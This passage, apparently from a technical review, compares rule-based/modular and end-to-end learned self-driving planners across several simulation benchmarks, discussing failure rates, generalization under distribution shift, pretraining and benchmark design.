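Each case involves up to three vehicles: the tested car, a car approaching on a road with priority, and a stationary car further along the tested car's route. The researchers first work out how well the tested car can brake and accelerate. Let *B*(*v*) be the distance it needs to stop from speed *v*. Let *AT*(*v*, *x*) be the time it takes to cover a distance *x* while accelerating from *v*, and *AV*(*v*, *x*) the speed it has reached by then. The tested car starts at exactly its stopping distance,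 *x* = *B*(*v*), from the place where the routes meet, so it can always wait. At a crossing of length *c* with a yield sign, it can also go first if

*v*_max · *AT*(*v*, *x* + *c*) ≤ *x*_a and *B*(*AV*(*v*, *x* + *c*)) ≤ *x*_f,

where *v*_max is the speed limit on the other road, *x*_a is the approaching car's distance from the crossing, and *x*_f is the distance from the far side of the crossing to the stationary car. The first condition means that the tested car clears the crossing before the other car arrives. The second means that it can still stop behind the stationary car.

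Apollo, an open-source modular system, needs 6.1 metres to stop when travelling at 5 metres per second. Starting 6.1 metres from a 24-metre crossing, it would take about 3.8 seconds to get across. A car driving at the 80 km/h speed limit covers about 84 metres in that time, so Apollo should wait if an approaching car is closer than that. Otherwise it can go, as long as it has about 20 metres beyond the crossing in which to stop again.

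The researchers varied both distances from 0 to 320 metres, using smaller steps where a system switched from waiting to going. They built similar cases for merging, lane changes and traffic lights. The approaching car ran the same autopilot as the tested car, so a collision counted against that autopilot whichever car caused it.

One study tested four modular autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones built into the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. They failed in 3,962 of 14,506 cases, or 27 percent.

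| Autopilot | Cases | Accidents | Traffic-rule violations | Software failures | Blocked the road | Share of cases failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 4,654 | 23 | 517 | 667 | 212 | 30% |
| Autoware | 2,269 | 184 | 331 | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| CARLA | 3,294 | 395 | 348 | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| LGSVL | 4,289 | 803 | 482 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

Failures were most common at crossings with a yield sign, at 50 percent of cases, and least common in merging, at 17 percent. Most of the failures at these crossings were violations such as entering the crossing while another car was in it.

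These autopilots ran as privileged planners, meaning that the simulator gave them the state of the surrounding traffic. In one group of merging cases, Apollo stood still until the approaching car had reached the merging point, then pulled out and hit its side. Apollo had an accurate description of the scene, but its rules for using that description were flawed.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) then applied the method to InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. MILE outputs driving commands directly, and the others output a path for a controller to follow. LMDrive is built on a language model. The researchers ran each case five times because the simulated sensor readings varied slightly between runs.

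They concluded that the two families had comparable overall failure rates and could not be told apart by their ability to handle critical situations. Both did fairly well at merging and often broke the rules at yield signs. There were still differences in how they failed:

- Only end-to-end systems left their route or the road. LMDrive often turned right at a crossing when its route went straight ahead, and sometimes drove onto the sidewalk.
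- None of the four end-to-end systems waited safely at yield signs, while three of the four modular ones did so in some cases.
- Three of the end-to-end systems never changed lanes, even when it was safe. Among the modular systems, only Autoware was that cautious.
- All four end-to-end systems sometimes failed a case after passing a harder version of it. Only Apollo did this among the modular systems.

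InterFuser's merging is an example of the last difference. It merged safely in all five runs with a stationary car 200 metres beyond the merging point, but one of five runs ended in a collision when the car was 240 metres away, which should be easier. Such behaviour makes a system hard to certify, because passing the hardest case no longer implies passing the easier ones. In the 2024 study, Li and colleagues argued for using AI only in perception and conventional design for decision-making.

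The equal failure rates are hard to interpret because the two kinds of system were tested under different conditions. The end-to-end systems had to work from simulated cameras and, except for MILE, lidar, while the modular ones received the true state, which favours the modular systems. But the end-to-end cars started at no more than 4 metres per second and could not exceed 6.5, while the modular cars started at up to 20. Li and colleagues warn that low speeds can hide design flaws, so this difference probably favours the end-to-end systems. Nobody has measured how large either effect is.

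The percentages also depend on which cases the researchers chose. They tested Apollo on 2,688 lane-change cases and Autoware on 381, presumably because they added cases where a system's decision changed, and Autoware's never did. Both studies tested the systems in rare, difficult situations without a familiar baseline, so they don't measure a generalization gap. A team that wrote its own rules for yield signs had presumably thought about many of these situations.

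### Five planners on a newer benchmark

*Self-driving cars* (Atasever, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on CARLA Leaderboard 2.0, a public benchmark with scenarios such as construction sites and cars that run red lights. The tests covered 17 types of scenario and three sets of routes. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction.

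| System | Authors' label | Input | 17 scenarios | 42 Routes | Town05 Long | Town05 Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Modular | True map and object states | 54.3 | 89.6 | 43.1 | 89.9 |
| MTR+MPC | Modular | Map and object histories | 11.9 | 19.2 | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Cameras, lidar | 23.8 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 72.4 |
| TransFuser++ | End-to-end | Cameras, lidar | 7.1 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 90.2 |
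| TCP | End-to-end | Camera | 12.6 | 67.1 | 63.9 | 89.0 |

PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, leads by a wide margin in the scenarios. At construction sites on a multi-lane road, it scored 42.8, while no end-to-end system reached 2. Atasever and colleagues conclude that accurate perception combined with deterministic planning currently works best, but they add that PDM-Lite's lead is unsurprising because it has access to the simulator's true state.

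PDM-Lite's lead is even weaker evidence about new conditions than that caveat suggests. Its developer wrote it for this benchmark, and its first step is to add detours around the four categories of obstacle that occur in the benchmark's scenarios. A construction site is therefore in distribution for its rules. The researchers had to adapt the end-to-end systems from older code, whose developers mostly didn't know what the scenarios would be, so many of the scenarios were probably new to those systems.

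MTR+MPC, a modular system, faced the clearest distribution shift. Its prediction network learned from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. In CARLA, the network predicted the movements of nearby cars, and an optimizer then searched for a safe path. The system had the lowest scores on all three sets of routes. The researchers blame overly cautious constraints in the optimizer and the mismatch between Waymo's data and CARLA. Missed detections can't explain the result, because the simulator supplied the object positions. As with PlanT 2.0 at the altered construction site, a clean description of objects did not make a learned component robust to unfamiliar input.

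PDM-Lite also did worse than every end-to-end system on Town05 Long, a set of ten long routes with many intersections. TCP, which used a single camera, beat it by 21 points. This result should carry some weight because PDM-Lite had the advantage in input, but ten routes is a small sample, and the researchers report only one score for each system on each set.

### What the comparisons can and can't isolate

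If two systems differ in structure, training data, sensors and years of engineering, a difference in their scores can't be divided among these causes. The results above suggest that causes other than structure have large effects. End-to-end networks trained with reinforcement learning and with imitation learning scored 76 points apart. PDM-Lite and MTR+MPC are both modular, but they scored 42 points apart in the scenarios. Among the four modular autopilots in the critical cases, the accident rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Apollo to 18.7 percent for LGSVL.

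The four modular systems' accident rates have a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points. If four end-to-end systems varied as much, the two family averages would have to differ by about 13 points, more than the modular average of 10 percent, for a standard test to distinguish the difference from chance. Four systems per family could reveal a design that caused far more accidents, but they would miss one that halved the number of accidents. Running more cases with the same eight systems would barely help.

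The choice of score also complicates these comparisons. When Li and colleagues ran their end-to-end systems on the earlier version of the CARLA leaderboard, MILE scored 65.9 on one set of routes and 10.0 on another. Transfuser came second overall despite causing the most collisions in normal traffic. Other vehicles were at fault in 25 of the 104 collisions in normal traffic, but these still lowered the tested system's score. InterFuser and MILE had few violations in the critical traffic-light cases, which tested timing, but both drove through a light that stayed red, which showed that they had passed the timing test by ignoring the signal.

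Whole-system comparisons are better at refuting general claims. The 2017 pipeline is a counterexample to the claim that a planner using engineers' categories will automatically cope with unfamiliar scenery. The privileged autopilots that failed a quarter of the critical cases show that correct categories aren't enough for safe planning. The imitation network performed far worse in the new town, and the end-to-end systems scored low at construction sites. Both results count against the claim that networks generalize simply because nobody restricted their input.

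Better test designs remove some of the confounding. nuPlan, a planning benchmark based on recorded traffic, gives every planner the same description of the scene, and *Fail2Drive* uses paired routes so that researchers can measure the generalization gap directly. But neither controls for differences in how the systems were built. To isolate the effect of structure, researchers have to keep the network, training data and sensors fixed and change only the scene representation.

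## Experiments that add or remove explicit scene representations

In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) came close to such a test. They trained the same steering network several times in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and varied what it received besides the camera image. With scene representations, it drove much better in parts of the map where it had not trained than it did with the image alone. Later experiments suggest that much of this benefit comes from the extra training signal, and that pretraining on large image collections can provide much of the same benefit without boxes or lanes.

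### One steering network with and without scene labels

The researchers recorded the game's autopilot on 100 short routes and trained the network to imitate its steering, while a conventional controller held the car at about 40 km/h. They then tested the network on 40 routes in a separate region of the map. A drive succeeded only if the car came within five metres of its destination without any damage. The training drives covered different weather and times of day, so the main difference in the test was the location.

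One version of the network received only the camera image. Another also received true scene representations from the game engine, including the class of each pixel (road, sidewalk, vehicle and so on), its distance and its motion. Adding the full set roughly doubled the success rate on the new routes, and did the same for a dirt bike on rough trails. Pixel classes and distances helped most.

No real car receives a perfect description of the scene, so Zhou and colleagues also trained a small vision network to predict the representations from the image. The steering network using these imperfect predictions still clearly outperformed the image-only version. As a control, they trained the same two networks on steering alone, without labels for classes or distances. The control needed about ten times as much driving data to match the version trained with labels.

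On training routes, the control and the versions with predicted or true representations all succeeded in 94 to 100 percent of drives, so their different scores on new routes reflect different generalization gaps. This is the most direct support so far for the hypothesis that structure prevents failures, but it comes from 40 routes in one game, and the researchers report the spread across repeated evaluations, not across repeated training. They also cite two independent studies of indoor navigation, by Sax and colleagues and by Mousavian and colleagues, in which agents with similar representations trained faster and generalized better, though in buildings with no moving traffic.

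### Separating the labels from the bottleneck

The control had the same layers as the version with labels, so the network's layout can't explain the difference. The labels could have caused it in two ways. First, like labels for auxiliary outputs, they gave the network more feedback per image, with 16,384 labelled pixels for each representation, while the control had only one steering angle. Second, because of the labels, the steering network received a description in the engineers' categories. The extra feedback might help even without that description. The steering network also received the camera image, so the experiment did not test a bottleneck.

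In *PARA-Drive* (2024), Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues varied the training tasks and the planner's input separately. They started from UniAD, an end-to-end network that converts camera images into a grid of learned features covering the ground around the car. Three modules use this grid to draw a map, predict the paths of detected objects, and predict which areas will be occupied. They tested the plans on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, by comparing each three-second plan with the human driver's path.

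In one set of experiments, the planner received only the feature grid and a driving command, so the three modules' outputs were auxiliary. The researchers then removed one module at a time from training.

| Modules trained alongside the planner | Planned collisions | Average path error | Plans leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, object paths, occupancy | 0.20% | 0.57 m | 0.32% |
| No map | 0.16% | 0.53 m | 0.71% |
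| No occupancy | 0.64% | 0.82 m | 4.19% |
| No object paths | 0.60% | 0.86 m | 4.05% |

Training the system without occupancy or object-path prediction tripled the planned collisions, although the planner never received either output. Training it without map prediction had little effect on collisions but more than doubled the share of plans that went off the road. Learning to predict these outputs can therefore improve plans even when the planner doesn't receive them. Engineers can switch off all three modules after training, which makes the system almost three times as fast as UniAD.

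In another set of experiments, Weng and colleagues replaced the planner's feature grid with the output of a single module. The planner had a collision rate of 0.14 percent and an average error of 0.54 metres when it received the object-path module's internal features, compared with 0.97 percent and 1.10 metres when it received only that module's boxes. Both versions had the same labels in training, so reducing the scene to boxes made planning worse here. But boxes contain no lanes, while the internal features can carry some information about the road. Giving the planner both boxes and a map would have tested a bottleneck more fairly.

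These are also open-loop results from familiar cities, and open-loop scores can be misleading. Weng and colleagues tested AD-MLP, a network that uses no camera and extrapolates from the car's recent motion. Its collision rate was 0.20 percent, close to their final system's 0.17 percent, because the car drives straight in most recordings. In scenes with turns and lane changes, the rate was 0.94 percent for AD-MLP and 0.14 percent for their system.

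### A planner without boxes or a map

A network might manage without predicting boxes or maps if its learned features carry enough information. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch et al., 2026) describes such a network, called DrivoR. It uses a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. The transformer had already learned general visual features from a large image collection, and it condenses each of four camera images into 16 vectors. From these 64 vectors, one part of DrivoR proposes 64 paths, and another predicts six scores for each path, such as whether it would cause a collision or leave the road. The car follows the path with the best combined score.

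NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, scores such plans from 0 to 100, and a collision or leaving the road can reduce the score to zero. On its standard test, DrivoR scored 93.7, compared with 94.8 for human drivers, 84.0 for PARA-Drive and 83.4 for UniAD. A system can therefore score high in familiar conditions without explicit intermediate representations.

DrivoR still depends on explicit structure during training. It learns to predict the six scores for each path it proposes, and the benchmark computes the correct scores from a map and the recorded positions of other road users. The engineers' categories determine which paths the network learns to prefer, but the car doesn't need to compute boxes or lanes while driving.

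Kirby and colleagues also tested DrivoR, without further training, in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets in 3D. Its scenarios come in four levels of difficulty.

| HUGSIM score | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 64.9 | 45.8 | 20.6 | 6.6 | 32.7 |
| DrivoR | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |

UniAD, which predicts objects, a map and occupancy, did better on the medium and hard scenarios and much worse on the extreme ones. Neither design did consistently better, and the networks differ in far more than their scene representations.

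### Perception modules as teachers

With a network like DrivoR, researchers can add perception labels without changing the planner. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) used perception modules as teachers only during training. They developed two techniques and tested them on six end-to-end networks.

The first technique, segmentation guidance, is meant to remove irrelevant background from the network's features. DrivoR represents each image patch as a vector *x* of 384 numbers. An added layer rewrites it as 1,536 channels *z*, each with a gate *g* that training drives towards 1 (open) or 0 (closed). The layer then subtracts what the closed channels contribute:

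*x*′ = *x* − *W*[(1 − *g*) ⊙ *z*],

where ⊙ multiplies channel by channel and *W* converts channels back into the original 384 numbers. To decide which gates to close, a separate segmentation network labels every patch during training. Suppose a channel's average activation is *u* on sky, vegetation and buildings, and *r* on roads, vehicles, people, signs and lights. Its removal score is (*u* − *r*) / (*u* + *r*), minus the median of this value over all channels. Training pushes channels with positive scores to close. It also requires that a simple classifier can still recover the driving-relevant classes from *x*′, which prevents the layer from discarding too much.

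Object-detection guidance changes how DrivoR groups whole scenes. A teacher model compresses the detected objects, the route and the expert's future path into 32 numbers. Training compares a scene with two others and moves DrivoR's summary of it closer to the summary of whichever one is more similar according to the teacher model. Two streets that look different should end up with similar summaries if each has a car braking ahead.

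The researchers tested both techniques on navhard, a difficult NAVSIM test with two stages. A network first plans from real camera images. It then plans from rendered images of the scene from shifted positions and angles, and its scores at the positions closest to where its first plan would have led are weighted most heavily. Navhard therefore measures how well a network recovers after drifting off the expert's path. It doesn't measure how well the network handles a new city or a new kind of object.

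With only its front camera, DrivoR averaged 46.3 on navhard. Segmentation guidance raised this to 46.7, object-detection guidance to 47.7, and the two together to 47.3. The 1.4-point gain from object-detection guidance is about three times its standard error, calculated from the spread between training runs. But the researchers tried four versions of the teacher, with different weights on its inputs, and only the one that left out the road layout beat plain DrivoR on navhard, so part of the gain may come from picking the best version. The published DrivoR with four cameras scored 48.3, so adding three cameras raised the score at least as much as the best teacher did.

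Segmentation guidance raised the average score of each of the six networks by only 0.3 to 1.0 points, which is within the usual variation between runs. But if it had no effect, all six would improve by chance only about once in 64 tries. Object-detection guidance alone lowered the scores of all four networks that had no separate vectors for summarizing a scene, because it altered the same features that their planners used. On NAVSIM's standard test, every version stayed within 0.3 points of its baseline. Any benefit appeared under distribution shift, as expected if structure prevents failures, but it was small.

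Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues tried the simpler idea of masking the background in DrivoR, scaling down each patch according to its share of sky, vegetation and buildings.

| DrivoR on navhard | Score |
|---|---|
| No masking | 46.3 |
| Background masked at the input | 42.9 |
| Random patches masked at the input | 39.7 |
| Background masked near the last layer | 45.1 |
| Random patches masked near the last layer | 45.3 |
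| Segmentation guidance | 46.7 |

They suggest that masking at the input fails because the early layers need the whole image to interpret its parts. Masking near the last layer fails because the transformer has already mixed information from every patch into every other, so a patch that shows a car also contains information about the sky. Deleting the sky patches leaves that information in place and removes any useful information that had reached the sky patches. This would explain why masking the background near the last layer did no better than masking at random, so categories that seem irrelevant to an engineer may not be safe to delete.

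### Pretraining compared with perception labels

Perception teachers may add little to DrivoR because it already has general visual features. Kirby and colleagues varied how its vision transformer was pretrained and tested each version on familiar roads. DrivoR scored 70.1 with random starting weights, 87.5 with weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k (a large collection of labelled photographs), and 90.0 with weights from DINOv2 (a model trained on images without labels).

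In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare labels and pretraining in one network. They trained a camera-only TransFuser with and without its auxiliary perception outputs. They also trained versions whose internal features had to resemble those of a large pretrained vision model, and tried five such models. The large model is needed only in training, so the network that drives the car stays the same size. The following results on NAVSIM's standard test come from their reported scores and gains.

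| TransFuser | No pretrained model to imitate | With one of five pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| No perception labels | 82.6 | 86.4 to 89.1 |
| Perception labels | 83.6 | 88.8 to 89.3 |

Perception labels alone added one point, while the best pretrained model alone added 6.5. Labels made almost no difference with the best model but raised the lowest result by 2.4 points, so they seem to compensate for a poorly chosen pretrained model. Imitating a model with random weights lowered the score, which suggests that the gains came from what the pretrained model had learned rather than from the extra training target.

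The same technique raised the navhard scores of three planners by 4.1, 5.3 and 16.4 points, compared with at most 1.4 for perception teachers on DrivoR. But the starting points differ, because DrivoR already had pretrained features. A lack of pretraining may also partly explain why labels helped so much in 2019, when Zhou and colleagues' control had to learn visual features from 3.5 hours of driving in a game. Repeating their experiment with a pretrained encoder in every version would show how much of the labels' benefit remains.

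The largest effect of pretraining under shift comes from a study in which no network had an object list, lanes or perception labels. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) used VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into closed-loop tests. The networks learned from rural drives on dry summer days with other cars present. The tests then changed one, two or three of five factors: the setting, season, weather, time of day and type of road user. A drive succeeded if it lasted 200 steps, just under seven seconds, without a failure.

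| Network | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no pretraining | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Vision transformer, no pretraining | 63% | 56% | 49% |
| Transformer on DINO features | 86% | 82% | 85% |
| Transformer on BLIP-2 features | 89% | 88% | 90% |

The driving network learned from the features of DINO and BLIP-2, two pretrained vision models whose weights stayed fixed. Across all the unfamiliar conditions, the success rate was 57.2 percent without pretrained features, 84.0 percent with DINO, and 88.5 percent with BLIP-2. DINO took about 40 milliseconds per image, but BLIP-2 took more than two seconds, which is far too slow for a car.

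A smaller generalization gap is therefore possible without engineers choosing the categories. But the cities and night scenes missing from the driving data were probably present in DINO's pretraining data, because large image collections presumably contain many of both. The test also consists mainly of keeping a car on the road for a few seconds, which requires much less knowledge of other road users than driving through a construction site does.

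### More recordings or more varied ones

Mallak and Maalouf also measured the effect of adding driving data without pretrained features. They report that success in unfamiliar conditions rose by 11.8 points when they went from 5 training recordings to 14, but the smaller set came from spring and the larger one from summer. With summer recordings in both cases, success rose by 4.8 points, from 52.4 to 57.2 percent. If the same proportional increase in recordings always cut failures by the same proportion, halving failures would take roughly 800 times as many recordings. This estimate rests on only two measurements, but pretraining raised success far more than any plausible increase in recordings of the same kind would.

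Varying the training data had a larger effect. For a network that used BLIP-2 features, adding rural night drives to the rural day drives in the training data raised success on city streets by day from 60.6 to 70.1 percent, even though the added drives included no cities. Success in the original conditions fell only from 100 to 98.3 percent.

Tests in a new city show the importance of variety more clearly. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) studies LAW, an end-to-end network that learns to predict how its own features will change. After training on about two hours of nuScenes recordings from Boston, LAW had an average path error of 0.60 metres in Boston and 5.86 metres in Singapore, and its planned collision rate rose from 0.32 to 6.19 percent. Adding 1.7 hours of training data from Singapore brought the error across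 both cities to 0.69 metres and the collision rate to 0.22 percent. This small amount of data removed almost all of the loss, but the second result is not a test of generalization to a new city, because Singapore was in the training data.

Pretraining sometimes did nearly as well. When LAW used an encoder pretrained on unlabelled nuScenes images, its error rose only from 0.79 metres in Boston to 0.95 in Singapore. But this result is fragile. With square instead of wide images, the same method's error in Singapore was 4.05 metres, and each number comes from a single training run. Because nuScenes covers both cities, the encoder may also have learned from unlabelled images of Singapore. In a later abstract, *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits only "some" of these pretraining methods with large reductions.

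Another experiment on the same two cities is more favourable to explicit structure. *SparseDrive* is an end-to-end network that represents the scene as a set of detected objects and map elements. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that SparseDrive, trained only on Boston, had an error of 0.61 metres there and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its error roughly doubled, whereas LAW's rose almost tenfold with its standard encoder. But SparseDrive trained for many more passes through the data than LAW, and LAW with its best encoder had a lower error in Singapore than SparseDrive. The comparison is consistent with a benefit from structure, but it can't separate that benefit from the effect of the additional training.

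More training data did not always improve transfer. Naeinian and colleagues trained TransFuser, with a standard encoder, on one NAVSIM city at a time and tested it in the others. Training on Boston gave the best average score, 56.8, although Boston supplied only 12 hours of recordings and Las Vegas supplied 73. The Boston and Las Vegas models were not tested on quite the same cities. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from networks that learn to predict driving scenes without labels. Kirby and colleagues list RAP, a network with a training set ten times the usual size, at 93.8 on NAVSIM's standard test, level with DrivoR. On navhard, RAP scored 39.6 and DrivoR scored 48.3.

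Data can therefore largely replace explicit structure when it includes the new condition or something visually close to it. Pretrained models extend this to many changes of appearance, because they were trained on far more scenes than any driving dataset contains. They are less likely to help when the correct action changes, and an object list alone doesn't help with that either. For example, traffic in Singapore keeps left, but a planner trained in Boston hasn't learned to turn into the left-hand lane, even if its encoder recognizes every road and vehicle in Singapore. The three-second open-loop tests mostly avoid this problem, since the recorded car usually starts in the correct lane and only has to follow it.

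## Rule-based and learned planners in rare traffic scenarios

The nuPlan benchmark isolates planning, because every planner receives the same objects, map and traffic lights. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes its 1,282 hours of human driving from Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Software labelled the recordings afterwards, and the benchmark uses those labels as ground truth. Each closed-loop test starts from a recorded moment and runs for 15 seconds. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

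A learned planner can perform worse in a new city even when it has correct labels. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver, a network that imitates human drivers, only on data from Las Vegas. In IDM traffic, it scored 57 out of 100 in Las Vegas, 50 in Boston, 32 in Pittsburgh and 18 in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The drop came from the planner rather than from perception, as it did with PlanT 2.0 and MTR+MPC.

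### How PDM-Closed chooses a path

The best-known rule-based planner on nuPlan is PDM-Closed, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. It works in five steps:

1. A graph search over the map finds a sequence of lanes along the route. Their centreline becomes the reference path.
2. The planner predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction for eight seconds.
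3. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds, from 20 to 100 percent of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centreline, one metre to its left and one metre to its right.
4. It simulates four seconds of driving along each candidate, including the errors that the car's controller would make.
5. It scores the results and picks the best candidate. If even that one leads to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

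The IDM sets the speed along each candidate. It computes the acceleration as

*a* · (1 − (*v* / *v*₀)^δ − (*m* / *s*)²),

where *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the current speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the distance to the vehicle ahead, *m* a safety margin and δ a constant that engineers choose. On an empty road the car accelerates until it approaches *v*₀. If the distance shrinks to *m*, the last term equals 1 and the car stops accelerating.

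Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, write the score of a candidate path as

*C*_col · *C*_area · *C*_min · (*w*₁*C*_ttc + *w*₂*C*_dir + *w*₃*C*_speed + *w*₄*C*_route + *w*₅*C*_comfort).

PDM-Closed scores each path by multiplying a weighted sum by three penalties, for causing a collision, leaving the drivable area and making too little progress. Any of these penalties can reduce the whole score to zero. The weighted sum rewards a long time to collision, the correct driving direction, a legal speed, progress along the route and a comfortable ride. nuPlan grades planners with nearly the same formula, so PDM-Closed searches directly for paths that will score well on the benchmark, an advantage that a network imitating human drivers doesn't have.

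In the cone scene, a row of cones blocks the car's lane, and a one-metre sideways shift would not get the car past them. Every candidate trajectory that reaches the cones causes a collision and scores zero, so the car brakes and waits. The scene description includes the free adjacent lane, but none of the 15 candidates leads there.

On Val14, a set of 1,118 common nuPlan scenarios, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92 when the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlled the other vehicles. IDM itself scored 77 as a planner, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72. Dauner and colleagues concluded that rule-based planning generalizes, contrary to what most research on learned planners had assumed. They noted that they had not tested unseen towns or new types of scenario.

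### Eighty altered scenarios

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata et al., 2024) tests planners in rare scenarios using a benchmark called interPlan. The benchmark modifies recorded nuPlan scenes by adding cones, parked cars, crashed vehicles or pedestrians, or by moving the destination to another lane. It has ten scenarios of each of eight types: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, parked cars to squeeze past, parked cars to overtake through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. The researchers did not retrain any planner for these scenarios. A planner scores zero if it causes a collision or gets stuck behind an obstacle.

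The last three columns of the table cover only the 30 lane-change scenarios.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan | Reached goal lane | Stayed on the road | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92 | 42 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| IDM | Rule-based | 77 | 31 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| IDM + MOBIL | Rule-based | 75 | 31 | 52% | 93% | 80% |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 33% | 60% | 93% |
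| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 | 40% | 60% | 43% |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 30% | 30% | 87% |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 | 17% | 73% | 67% |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 50 | 4 | 30% | 30% | 47% |

The rule-based planners lost 54 to 60 percent of their score, and the learned planners lost 54 to 92 percent. The rule-based planners also scored higher and, with one exception, had smaller generalization gaps. The exception, PDM-Open, lost the same share of its score as PDM-Closed. PDM-Open is a small network whose only inputs are the centreline and the car's own recent motion.

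PDM-Closed came first although it cannot change lanes. It never reached the goal lane in the 30 lane-change scenarios, yet it averaged 62 points on them, because a missed lane change lowers only one part of a weighted average, while a collision reduces the whole score to zero. Those scenarios accounted for 56 percent of its total score. On the other five types it averaged 30, compared with 23 for PDM-Open and 18 for DTPP, so its lead over the best learned planner shrinks from 17 points overall to 7. It scored highest, 74 points, when passing parked cars, because a one-metre shift is often enough there. At accident sites it stopped behind the wreck and scored zero.

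PDM-Closed's score of 42 therefore mostly measures how safely a planner behaves when it can't do the task. That safety still has value, since GameFormer left the road in 70 percent of the lane-change scenarios and PDM-Closed never did. In a situation nobody had planned for, PDM-Closed's rules made it wait instead of swerve, which kept it on the road but guaranteed that it wouldn't complete the task.

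With ten scenarios per type, luck also affects the scores. PDM-Open had no input that could represent a parked car, and it passed one only because it failed to follow a curve. Giving a planner more options can also make it perform worse. PDM-Closed scored 48 in the jaywalker scenarios, compared with 66 for the plain IDM. In one of them, PDM-Closed steered around the pedestrians at high speed, where the IDM would have stopped.

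An experiment in the same study suggests that missing maneuvers were a large part of the problem. Hallgarten and colleagues let a language model choose between following the lane, merging, overtaking and waiting, and left the exact path to PDM-Closed. The best version, which used a small 7-billion-parameter model, scored 53 and reached the goal lane in 43 percent of lane-change scenarios. Language models that produced the path themselves scored 16 to 22.

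### Rules written after the test

Ghosh and colleagues added the missing options to PDM-Closed. Their rule-based planner, RAD, repeats its lane search at every time step and generates candidates in neighbouring lanes, including oncoming lanes. It adds a term to the score that rewards ending closer to the destination. When the road is blocked, it reduces the penalties for driving on the wrong side or leaving the drivable area. It also adds candidate paths taken from recorded human driving, so it doesn't rely only on hand-written rules.

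The rule-based planner RAD scored 72 on interPlan. The best learned planner in the comparison, LAD, scored 40. LAD is built on a small language model and takes the same explicit scene as input. A hybrid of the two scored 74, but its lead over RAD is equivalent to less than two perfectly driven scenarios, which are worth 1.25 points each.

The improvement shows that readable code can make a planner easier to fix. Ghosh and colleagues could point to the line of PDM-Closed's code that generates new reference paths only in the first time step, where the planner's developers had left a comment about finding further conditions for replanning. A network that imitates human drivers has no such line to correct, so its developers would have to change its data, training or architecture and test the result.

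It is much less clear that the rules generalized. interPlan had been public since 2024, and RAD's additions closely match its scenario types: neighbouring lanes for lane changes, oncoming lanes for overtaking, and relaxed penalties for accident sites. Ghosh and colleagues also checked their additions on interPlan scenarios outside the 80 in the benchmark. The finished planner scored 93 on those scenarios and 72 on the benchmark, so either those scenarios were easier or the rules fitted them better. RAD's engineers knew what kinds of scene to expect, so RAD's 72 is closer to an in-distribution score, unlike PDM-Closed's 42, which is out of distribution.

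Ghosh and colleagues respond to the charge of overfitting by arguing that changing lanes and replanning are general driving skills, and that RAD did no worse than PDM-Closed on Val14 (92.3 points against 92.1). The first argument is persuasive, since any driver needs these skills. The second is weak, because a rule that takes effect only when the road is blocked can hardly lower the score in ordinary traffic. RAD also gained five points on Test14-Hard, a set of difficult recorded scenes. But those scenes were selected because PDM-Closed did badly on them, which favours a successor that fixes that planner's specific weaknesses.

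Here the engineers did the generalizing, by working out what the failures had in common and writing rules that cover more than the scenes they had seen. This process can make a fleet safer over the years, but it doesn't help the first car that meets a new situation. To measure what the rules themselves contribute, researchers would have to freeze every planner's code and weights before anyone designs the scenarios. interPlan's test of PDM-Closed met that condition, but its tests of planners developed since then can't.

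### Learning without human drivers

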